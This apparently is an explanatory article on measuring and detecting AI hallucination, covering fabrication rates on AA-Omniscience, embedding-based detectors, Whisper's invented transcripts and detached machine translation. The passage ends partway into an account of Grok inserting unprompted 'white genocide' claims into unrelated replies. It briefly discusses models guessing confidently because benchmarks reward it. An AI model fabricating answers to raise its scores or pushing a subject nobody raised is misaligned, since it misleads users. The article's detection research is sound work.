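"Calibration" here means how often a model generates a statement compared with how often such statements occur in natural text, which is unrelated to a number like the Apple model's 98.8. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that chat assistants must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never fabricates.

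*Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem's framework is limited because it has no notion of truth apart from the source documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This matters little for birthdays, where almost any new statement is false, but it matters more when a model correctly combines known facts into a new one.

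The arithmetic in the argument about scoring is correct, but the claim that benchmarks are the reason models keep guessing is an inference. The experiment with four models shows that a stated penalty changes which method wins, but it doesn't show that training for such scores would make models fabricate less. The audit also suggests that other causes matter, because developers of small models all face much the same benchmarks, yet Llama was confidently wrong about half as often as the Apple model.

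A more practical difficulty is that the threshold rule works only for a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Penalties can reward that ability, but a model without it has no good way to respond to them. If the Apple model acted on its stated confidence, it would answer nearly everything even at a penalty of 9. If it knew only that 29% of its answers are correct, it would do best to leave every question unanswered whenever the penalty was above about 0.4.

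Choosing the penalty is also partly arbitrary. As Kalai and colleagues note, an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Their scheme also treats every error as equally bad and makes no allowance for less precise answers, such as giving the decade when the year is uncertain.

### Fabrication rates of leading models in late 2026

One prominent benchmark already separates wrong answers from abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. Each response counted as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted, and three figures summarise the results:

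- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The net score is the share answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, times 100. This is a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model failed to get right. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions.

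The best net score rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, according to leaderboards from the benchmark's publisher, Artificial Analysis. Higher accuracy did not always come with more restraint. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrong.

A revised version with 3,000 questions followed in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

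The published figures are enough to work out how two of these models divided their responses. Fable 5.1's wrong answers are 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so if *c* is its accuracy, then *c* − 0.11(1 − *c*) = 0.54, which gives an accuracy of about 59%. The last three columns show the net score each would get from the same responses under different penalties:

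| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 wins if errors carry no penalty, and Carbon wins by a wide margin if each error loses three points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had included the higher penalty.

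A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model either. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't have been above about 48%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but Artificial Analysis did not list it among the leaders on accuracy or net score. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth out of 36 at the benchmark's launch.

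These rates don't apply to everyday use, where questions are often easier and many assistants can search the web. They may also overstate fabrication in the strict sense, because "not attempted" covers only responses that give no answer, so a hedged wrong answer probably still counts as wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one attempt to reward abstention in a headline ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had urged. The company's overall index of model intelligence gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a separate weight of 5%. A model that abstains instead of guessing wrongly now scores slightly higher on the index, though a lucky guess still raises its score more.

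## Measuring whether an answer has left its subject

Features such as length and hedging, which barely helped detect the Apple model's errors, depend on the answer alone. A detector can also compare the answer with the question, or with a document supplied with the question, and flag the answer if it has changed subject. This comparison requires a single answer and an embedding model.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tries to work out which errors such a comparison can find. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its May 2026 version differs a good deal from the first. It divides errors into three types:

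| Marín's name | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | The answer ignores the supplied text and stays close to the question | A reply that mostly repeats the question |
| Confabulation | The answer brings in content foreign to the question | CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, described as a way to correct protein folding |
| Factual error | A detail is wrong within the right subject | Sydney as the capital of Australia |

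"Confabulation" has yet another meaning here, which has nothing to do with whether the answer changes between runs. The name "foreign content" is clearer.

The May version defines these types by where an answer lies in embedding space, so some of its predictions are true by definition, as in *DECK*. For example, it classes an answer as unfaithful if the answer is closer to the question than to the source, which is what one of the two measures computes. The informative test is whether the measures identify answers that people judge to be wrong.

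### The two measures in two dimensions

Marín scales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The distance between two texts is then the angle θ between their embeddings.

The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI), which Marín (2025) introduced in *Semantic Grounding Index*, divides one angle by another:

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source).

A score above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. A score below 1 means the answer has stayed closer to the question, which Marín calls semantic laziness.

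The Directional Grounding Index, written Γ, needs no source, but it does need a reference set of questions with verified answers:

1. For each reference pair, subtract the question's embedding from the answer's and scale the resulting arrow to length 1.
2. Average these arrows and scale the average to length 1. Call it *μ*.
3. Compute the same kind of arrow, *δ*, for the answer under test.
4. Γ is the cosine of the angle between *δ* and *μ*.

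A value near 1 means that the answer departs from its question in the usual direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a user asks when the lighthouse at Carrow Point, a fictional place, opened, and supplies a local history that gives the year as 1874. The question's embedding is (1, 0) and the source's is (0.28, 0.96). Two reference pairs have the arrows (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which average to (−0.3, 0.9), or (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1.

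If the correct answer lies at (0.6, 0.8), its arrow from the question is (−0.4, 0.8), or (−0.45, 0.89) after scaling. Γ is then 0.45 × 0.32 + 0.89 × 0.95, or about 0.99. Other answers might score like this:

| Answer | Embedding | Angle to question | Angle to source | SGI | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1874" | (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° | 20.6° | 2.58 | 0.99 |
| "It opened in 1861" | (0.62, 0.78) | 51.7° | 22.1° | 2.34 | 0.99 |
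| Repeats the question | (0.96, 0.28) | 16.3° | 57.5° | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| A paragraph on bread | (0.6, −0.8) | 53.1° | 126.9° | 0.42 | −0.71 |
| A paragraph on football | (−0.6, 0.8) | 126.9° | 53.1° | 2.39 | 0.71 |

Only SGI detects the answer that repeats the question, and neither test detects the wrong year. Γ is lower for both irrelevant paragraphs, but SGI does not flag the one on football, because that paragraph is further from the question than from the source. Marín therefore excludes off-topic continuations from what SGI is meant to detect.

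### Scores that don't carry over

Marín tested SGI on 10,000 questions from HaluEval, for which ChatGPT had written wrong answers on request. Its AUROC averaged 0.805 across five embedding models. According to a March version of *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a threshold that flagged 5% of the good answers caught 38% of the bad ones.

For Γ, the first version computed the reference direction on one benchmark and tested it on the others:

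| Reference set | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogues | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogues | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 within a benchmark but averaged 0.50 across benchmarks, which is no better than chance. The reference directions of the three sets were almost at right angles. Marín concluded that Γ had captured the style a model writes in when told to make something up, and that this style differs between benchmarks.

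HaluEval contains very simple clues to which answers are correct. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) excludes it from its tests. On HaluEval, picking the shortest answer finds the correct one 95.9% of the time, and a classifier that sees only which words occur separates right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that wrong answers tend to be longer there, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. An AUROC of 0.99 on these questions is therefore weak evidence about embeddings. SGI may also benefit from length, since a longer answer has more room to repeat the question's words.

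In TruthfulQA, the truthful answers are longer than the false ones, the reverse of HaluEval, and they are also more hedged. A detector that had learned from HaluEval to treat long answers as wrong would do worse than chance on TruthfulQA. The scores of 0.47 and 0.43 between HaluEval's questions and TruthfulQA fit this, but they are too close to 0.5 to confirm it.

Marín's explanation also can't account for every result in the table, since people wrote TruthfulQA's false answers. The 0.76 for that set is doubtful too, because in the March version, the direction computed from 80% of the data had an AUROC of 0.535 on the rest, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

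### Errors written by people

The first version compared these results with results on 142 pairs of correct and human-written wrong answers about finance, medicine and law. Γ reached an AUROC of 0.958 on these pairs and lost only 3.8% when applied across subjects. An entailment model reached 0.611 in the March version. Marín called the method production-ready.

However, the wrong answers were written to represent foreign content, with redefined terms and invented institutions and mechanisms. The result shows that Γ can find clear examples of what it was designed to find, but not how common such errors are among the mistakes people or models make.

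The May version uses a new set of 212 pairs from nine fields, including programming, history and geography. One person without expert knowledge wrote the incorrect answers from memory, while the correct answers came from authoritative sources. Paired answers had to be within 20% of each other in length, which removes the easiest clue. But the correct and incorrect answers still come from different sources, so a detector might partly recognise who wrote them.

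Many of the new errors are also harder to find because they stay within the vocabulary of their subject. Asked about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the writer invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65, all in ordinary financial terms. Marín expects such an answer to lie close to the correct one. The CRISPR answer is easier to find because it borrows words such as "chaperones" and "refolding" from another part of biology. The May version used plain cosine similarity between question and answer, not Γ, to get the separation it reports on these pairs.

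Errors that a person invents for a test may still differ from those a model makes in ordinary use. The most relevant results are therefore those from the March version on three sets of model-written text in which people had marked the errors:

| Dataset | Pairs | AUROC of Γ | AUROC of entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (32 specialist fields) | 900 | 0.695 | 0.452 |
| FELM (general knowledge and writing) | 81 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
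| WikiBio (biographies) | 102 | 0.581 | 0.712 |

Γ clearly beat the entailment model only on ExpertQA, and its result on WikiBio could be due to chance. The directions partly transferred between datasets. The one computed on ExpertQA scored 0.822 on FELM, and the one computed on FELM scored 0.653 on ExpertQA. These signals are useful, but their scores are far below 0.958.

All these figures come from Marín, and some differ between versions even though the data are the same. For example, the entailment model's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.539 in the March version and 0.311 in the May version.

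### What this means for benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, not the detector alone. For example, Γ scores anywhere from 0.38 to 0.99 with the same formula, depending on where the reference direction and the test errors come from.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with naive classifiers. On HaluEval, the comparison with naive classifiers would have exposed the length clue. Another precaution is to avoid artificial errors, as *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) does by building its benchmark from conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes.

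Artificial errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that a model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. The researchers checked 1,161 authentic reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. One detector caught all 20, so it must have learned something more general than the style of the model that inserted the training errors. It also flagged 22.1% of the error-free reviews. If each error was in a different review, that makes about 252 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms were correct.

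### Why a wrong date hardly moves the embedding

An embedding model of this kind learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the two embeddings in each pair closer together. Whether texts belong together depends on their subject, vocabulary and sentence pattern, so "It opened in 1861" fits a question about the lighthouse as well as "It opened in 1874" does. The training doesn't reward the model for separating the true sentence from the false one.

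In the May version, Marín adopts the working hypothesis that such errors can't be detected from angles, and notes that it has not yet been formally proved. Groundlens, a software package built on the two measures, presents this hypothesis as a theorem.

SGI probably can't detect a wrong figure even when the user supplies a document with the correct one. The first version suggested that it should, because the wrong figure is then unfaithful to the document, but SGI relies on the same embeddings. In the lighthouse example, the source gives the correct year, yet the wrong answer still has an SGI of 2.34, well above 1. An entailment model or a judge is more promising because it can compare the two years directly.

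An experiment by another independent researcher supports this doubt, though it tests a simpler comparison than SGI. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built a detector that combines embedding similarity, entailment and word-level similarity between an answer and its source. In one test, Sinha replaced correct answers with answers to other questions, and the detector caught 95.8% of the swaps with no false alarms. But when set to catch about 95% of the errors in HaluEval, it also flagged every correct answer.

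Sinha calls the HaluEval errors real, although ChatGPT wrote them on request. The RAGTruth result, where the detector flagged 88% of the good answers, is better evidence because those errors arose while models were answering questions and summarising documents. The entailment score on its own also failed on HaluEval, so not every entailment model is an adequate replacement for embeddings. GPT-4o-mini as a judge caught only 67% of HaluEval's errors, but it flagged only 7% of the correct answers. To catch the same share of errors, the similarity-based detector would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers.

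Embedding similarity can therefore be excellent at noticing that an answer belongs to a different question, and nearly useless for checking a detail.

### Working back from the answer to the question

A question and a good answer may look quite different, especially if the answer is long. Answer relevance avoids this problem by comparing questions with questions. A language model reads only the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. The program embeds these questions and averages their cosine similarity to the real one:

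relevance = (1/*n*) × Σ cos(*gᵢ*, *q*),

where *q* is the embedding of the real question and *g*₁ to *gₙ* are those of the generated questions.

Suppose someone asks how long bread dough should rise, and the answer ends with a paragraph on the decline of lighthouses. Two of the three generated questions are about dough and have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8. The third is about why lighthouses closed and has a similarity of 0.1. The average is 0.6, which might pass, so it helps to check the lowest value too. If the question-writing model writes questions only about dough, the score won't reflect the insertion at all.

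Answer relevance doesn't measure truth either. Given the answer "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1861", the model will generate a question about when the lighthouse opened, so this wrong answer gets a nearly perfect score. An honest "I don't know" may get a low one, because it gives the model no subject to ask about. The method also requires extra model calls, and its score can vary between runs because the generated questions do.

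### Finding where the subject changes

A single score for a long answer can hide a short off-topic passage. If nine sentences have a similarity of 0.9 to the subject and one has 0.2, the average is still 0.83.

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) scores each sentence of an answer separately by comparing it with every sentence of the source and keeping the highest similarity. The sentence with the lowest score has the least support. This method requires a source, as do measures that compare a translation with its original.

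When there is no source text to compare the answer with, a program can measure how similar each sentence of the answer is to the next. If a five-sentence answer switches from bread to lighthouses, the four similarity scores might be 0.71, 0.66, 0.12 and 0.74. The change is between the third and fourth sentences, where the score drops to 0.12. Short sentences such as "This takes an hour" contain little to compare, so comparing groups of two or three sentences usually gives more consistent scores, but it locates the change less exactly.

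Gradual drift produces no such drop. An answer can move from bread to ovens to gas to energy policy with a similarity of 0.6 at every step. Comparing each segment with the question as well would reveal the drift, because similarity to the question falls steadily. The two comparisons also distinguish a digression that returns to the subject from one that does not.

### Departures that the reader wants

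Many good answers leave the subject for good reason. Someone who asks for a biscuit recipe with honey for an eight-month-old baby should get a warning about infant botulism, even though the question was about baking. An explanation of voltage may include three sentences about water pressure in pipes as an analogy. A detector that measures only topic shift would flag both answers.

Raising the tolerance for all answers would reduce these false alarms but miss short insertions. A better tolerance would depend on how far good answers to the same kind of question usually move from the subject. An answer to a request for a date has little reason to leave the subject, while an explanation for beginners often needs an analogy. After an analogy, the answer also tends to return to the subject, so its similarity to the question recovers after a few sentences. The similarity doesn't recover in this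 way when an answer ends with a warning.

Checking whether a passage recurs across unrelated prompts helps distinguish an off-topic insertion from a relevant warning. A warning about infant botulism appears when a prompt mentions honey and a baby, but an off-topic insertion also turns up in answers about spreadsheets. Even a crude similarity score should reveal an extreme topic shift, such as the Grok chatbot's replies about a political subject that nobody had raised. For a single milder case, someone still has to read the flagged passage and decide whether it helps with the question. A judge model could do the first round of review if its instructions mention warnings and analogies as legitimate reasons to change the subject.

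## Text with no connection to its source

Transcripts and translations can always be compared with their source. Recordings without speech are the simplest case, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that any text is then an error, so nobody has to judge whether a sentence fits the recording.

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes text even when the audio contains no speech. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into activations, and its decoder, a language model, writes the transcript from them. To return an empty transcript, the decoder has to produce the end marker immediately. If the audio provides little information, the decoder may instead produce text that was common in its training data.

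### "Thank you" to nobody

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper's large-v3 version on 301,317 files without speech or music. Most were recordings of everyday sounds, and the rest were artificial noise and silence. Whisper wrote words on 121,378 of them, or 40.3%. A few phrases dominated:

| Text | Share of invented transcripts |
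|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.5% |

The ten most common texts accounted for half of all the inventions. At the other extreme, almost 40,000 texts occurred only once.

How often Whisper wrote text depended heavily on the length of the recording and little on the kind of sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 files to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. The text usually changed with the length, so most of these phrases can't be mishearings of a particular sound.

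These phrases probably come from video subtitles. The best clue is the credit to Amara, a subtitling community, because it belongs in a subtitle file and people rarely say it aloud. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations, and one of these transcripts ended with a similar credit in German. A model trained on subtitles that appear over silence or closing music would learn to associate that audio with that text. This explanation is an inference from the phrases, since none of these studies traced one to a training file.

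### Inventions in real interviews

Some inventions are harder to recognise. In another of the Swiss German conversations, a woman talked about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." In a report carried by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper making up whole sentences.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often this happens in speech transcription. They used 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a control group. They transcribed every segment in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments,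 or 1.4% of the total. In one, the speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and each transcript added a different invented cooking instruction.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence, such as killings in a story about a boy and an umbrella. Others included made-up relatives or illnesses, thanked viewers, or directed the reader to a website.

The true rate is probably higher, because this consistency check misses any invented text that comes out the same both times, as a stock phrase such as "thanks for watching" easily could.

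Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since 41% of the aphasia group's audio contained no voice, compared with 15% of the control group's. In Koenecke and colleagues' statistical model, raising the share of audio without voice from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

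By December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test provides little evidence about where the other services fail.

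Later results contradict that conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not the Whisper model, tested newer systems on noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text on 25.2% of them, and FunASR on 29.3%. The paper's own model did so on 4.5%, but its developers also built the test set.

### Deleting phrases or removing silence

One remedy is to delete phrases the model is known to invent from the transcript. Barański and colleagues listed texts that appeared more than four times in transcripts of non-speech recordings and that a separate language model rated as improbable English. The second condition helps keep ordinary speech from being deleted, but it also keeps "thank you", the most common invention, off the list. Their program first removes repetitions and then deletes the listed phrases.

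The other remedy is a speech detector, a small program that finds the parts of a recording that contain a voice. Whisper then receives only those parts.

To compare the two, the researchers added sounds before and after spoken sentences and measured the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Remedy | Word error rate |
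|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping silence | 39.8% |
| Removing repetitions and listed phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% |
| Silero and the phrase list together | 6.5% |

The choice of speech detector matters, since WebRTC did much worse than the phrase list and Silero did much better. The paper reports that the phrase list reduced detected inventions to 0.0%, but this was inevitable because the researchers detected inventions using the same list and the same test for repetitions.

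Filtering with a phrase list also deletes phrases that someone really said. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, collected 40,891 phrases in 100 languages and checked how often Whisper's output matched one exactly. On recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs matched, compared with roughly 20% on recordings with speech. A match is therefore good evidence that Whisper invented the phrase only if something else, such as a speech detector, shows that nobody was talking. However, any quiet speech the detector misses never reaches Whisper.

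### Quieter models that miss real speech

Zolkepli also tested newer Whisper versions, including one that the company Mesolitica retrained for Malay. Its training data included non-speech audio. The last column shows how often each model correctly transcribed a stock phrase that a synthetic voice really spoke:

| Model | Words on silence | Words on non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
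| large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Mesolitica's retrained turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The retrained model produces far less invented text, but it also misses more real phrases, and it returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase. It has therefore not simply learned to recognise silence. A test with only silent recordings would rank it first because the test would not measure missed speech.

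The 89.9% for large-v3 is more than twice the rate that Barański and colleagues found for the same model. They set the language to English and mostly kept Whisper's default settings, while Zolkepli did not set a language and switched off one of the safeguards. The recordings also differed, and the choice of recordings can change the result greatly. Zolkepli found long repetitions or text produced for silence in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of unedited video sound, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and videos cut to the parts with speech.

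To fix this, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 on non-speech recordings with empty transcripts and on synthetic voices speaking the stock phrases. Across 33 pairs of training runs, adding the spoken phrases reduced text on voice-free recordings in 31 and improved the recovery of phrases that were actually spoken in 32. The best model produced text for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

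That model did worse in other languages, with the average character error rate rising from 0.305 to 0.398 across 58 languages. The improvement on spoken phrases may also be smaller with real speakers, because the training and test clips both used synthetic voices.

Researchers with access to the activations can also change them to reduce invented text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signs in the encoder that the model would invent text, before the decoder had written anything. By shifting the encoder's activations, they cut the rate at which large-v3 invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% without such a loss.

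### Repetition loops

A repetition loop is output that keeps repeating a word or phrase without a reason in the source. Barański and colleagues give the example "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". Each repeat becomes part of the text that the decoder continues, which can make another repeat more likely. Unlike a stock phrase, a loop may begin with words that someone really said.

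Loops are easy to find by counting repeated tokens, and a few of them can distort an average. Zolkepli looked for runs of at least six identical tokens. About 1% of the retrained turbo model's transcripts of Malaysian speech contained such a run, and excluding those transcripts lowered the model's word error rate from 60.7% to 33.9%.

However, people also repeat themselves, so a program that deletes every repetition will delete some real speech. Timing can help tell the difference. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a Whisper variant with precise timestamps, produced loops on ten of the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had used. Its developers removed them by deleting every word shorter than 50 milliseconds, which is too short for normal speech.

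A second model may help too. Whisper turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips that had made large-v3 loop.

### Three kinds of detached translation

Researchers had described similar failures in machine translation before Whisper existed. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular kinds of faulty training data could produce both repetitive translations and fluent ones unrelated to the source.

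Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, then collected examples that arose without deliberate interference. They trained a German–English model, had it translate about 1.3 million other sentences and picked 3,415 translations that various detectors found suspicious. Professional translators judged 294 of these to be detached from the source, of three types:

| Type | Meaning of the German source | Translation |
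|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory (86): wrongly repeats words or phrases | If the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached (90): fluent, with a large part unrelated to the source | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm …" |
| Fully detached (118): fluent and entirely unrelated | Move into the rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

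A wrong name or date doesn't count as detached, because the model at least tried to translate that part of the source.

The 118 fully detached translations resemble Whisper's stock phrases. They included only 44 different texts. Just four were exact copies of training sentences, but the texts contained long passages that were frequent in the training data.

Simple text checks missed most of the failures. One check flags a translation if its most repeated four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the source's most repeated one. It raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory translations. It misses the aporia example because "the name of aporia" occurs twice and no four-word sequence in the source occurs more than once, a difference of only one.

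### Probability, attention and similarity

Sequence log-probability performed best in this first comparison among the detectors that needed no human translation. It is the average logarithm of the token probabilities, so it is low when perplexity is high.

Another approach to detecting detached translations uses attention. For each word it writes, a translation model gives each source token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. Averaging a token's weights over the whole translation gives its share of the attention. In a detached translation, most of the attention may go to a full stop or another token with little meaning.

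Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how unusual such a pattern is. Optimal transport computes the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if both were piles of earth. Their detector makes this comparison in two ways.

First, it compares the pattern with equal attention to every token. If moving weight costs the same over any distance, the work is half the sum of the differences:

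½ Σ |*πᵢ* − 1/*n*|,

where *πᵢ* is the weight of source token *i* and *n* the number of tokens. For a source of four tokens, the fairly even weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.10. If 0.90 falls on the last token and the others get 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the result is 0.65.

Second, it compares the pattern with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. This comparison measures how far weight must move to make two patterns match, so moving a weight of 0.3 by two positions adds 0.6 to the distance. The score is the average distance to the four most similar patterns. The combined detector uses the first comparison's score if it is extreme and the second's otherwise.

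In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita and colleagues compared each translation directly with its source using LaBSE, a cross-lingual embedding model. LaBSE is trained to pick the true translation of a sentence from several candidates, which is close to what a detector has to do.

On the annotated translations, each approach did well on a different type. The table gives AUROCs and includes CometKiwi, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation:

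| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Attention compared with equal weights | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Attention compared with good translations | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Both attention comparisons | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| Similarity to the source (LaBSE) | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |
| Predicted quality (CometKiwi) | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |

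LaBSE was best at detecting both kinds of fluent detached text. CometKiwi was best at detecting oscillatory translations. LaBSE did less well on these, probably because a sentence that repeats itself can still be about the right subject.

The comparison may slightly favour LaBSE, which was not used to select translations for annotation. The annotated set includes the translations that log-probability and an older attention rule ranked as most suspicious, and therefore many of those two methods' false alarms.

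### What combining detectors gained

The detectors miss different cases, so Himmi, Staerman and colleagues combined them in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024). Their method rescales each detector's score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores in a reference set. It then multiplies each original score by its rescaled value and adds up the results. The method needs no labelled examples.

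On the German–English data, combining six detectors raised the AUROC to 0.941, from 0.917 for LaBSE alone. At a threshold that catches 90% of detached translations, the combination wrongly flagged 17.1% of the other translations, compared with 26.9% for LaBSE. The best pair of detectors already reached an AUROC of 0.933 and wrongly flagged 20.7%.

The gain was less clear on a second dataset with ten language directions. AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.912, but log-probability alone had the same false-alarm rate as the combination, 28.9%.

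These false alarm rates would be far too high for everyday translation, where earlier studies found detached output in 0.2% to 2% of cases. If 1% of translations were detached, a detector with a 17.1% false alarm rate would be right in only about one alarm in twenty. Ordinary translations should cause fewer false alarms than this set, though, because the researchers chose translations that already looked suspicious.

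False alarms also do less harm if the system retries instead of refusing. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with a low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one with the best predicted quality. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of detached ones fell by about two-thirds. Fully detached translations were the hardest to repair.

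### Chat models without a source

None of these experiments tested a chat assistant, so we can only infer which results apply to one. When a user asks for a translation or a summary, the source is in the prompt and a program can compare the output with it. When a user asks an open question, the program can only compare the output with the question, and embedding similarity between the two gives a weaker signal.

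The attention detector is harder to apply to chat models. Translation models of this kind have separate attention weights for the source, but most chat models process the prompt and the answer as a single sequence, so using the detector would first require separating the prompt's influence from that of the answer so far. Log-probability is easier to compute if the service provides token probabilities.

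Loop detection and phrase lists need only the output text, so they also work for chat models, but someone must first identify the phrases to list. This was easy for Whisper because any text it produced from silent audio was invented. The closest equivalent for a chat model is a large set of unrelated prompts, since a phrase that recurs across the answers is unlikely to come from the questions. An operator can then count how often that phrase appears in everyday traffic. Common expressions remain a problem, as "thank you" was for Whisper, because only an unusual frequency distinguishes them from normal use.

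## Grok and a subject nobody had asked about

On 14 May 2025, a user of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to confirm a baseball pitcher's salary. The reply went on to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa. For several hours that day, Grok brought up the same subject in replies to posts about television, politics and pets.

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok. When users mention @grok in a post, its account replies publicly. "White genocide" refers to the claim that white South African farmers are the victims of a campaign of racial killing. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed this claim, as VentureBeat notes.

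### What users saw

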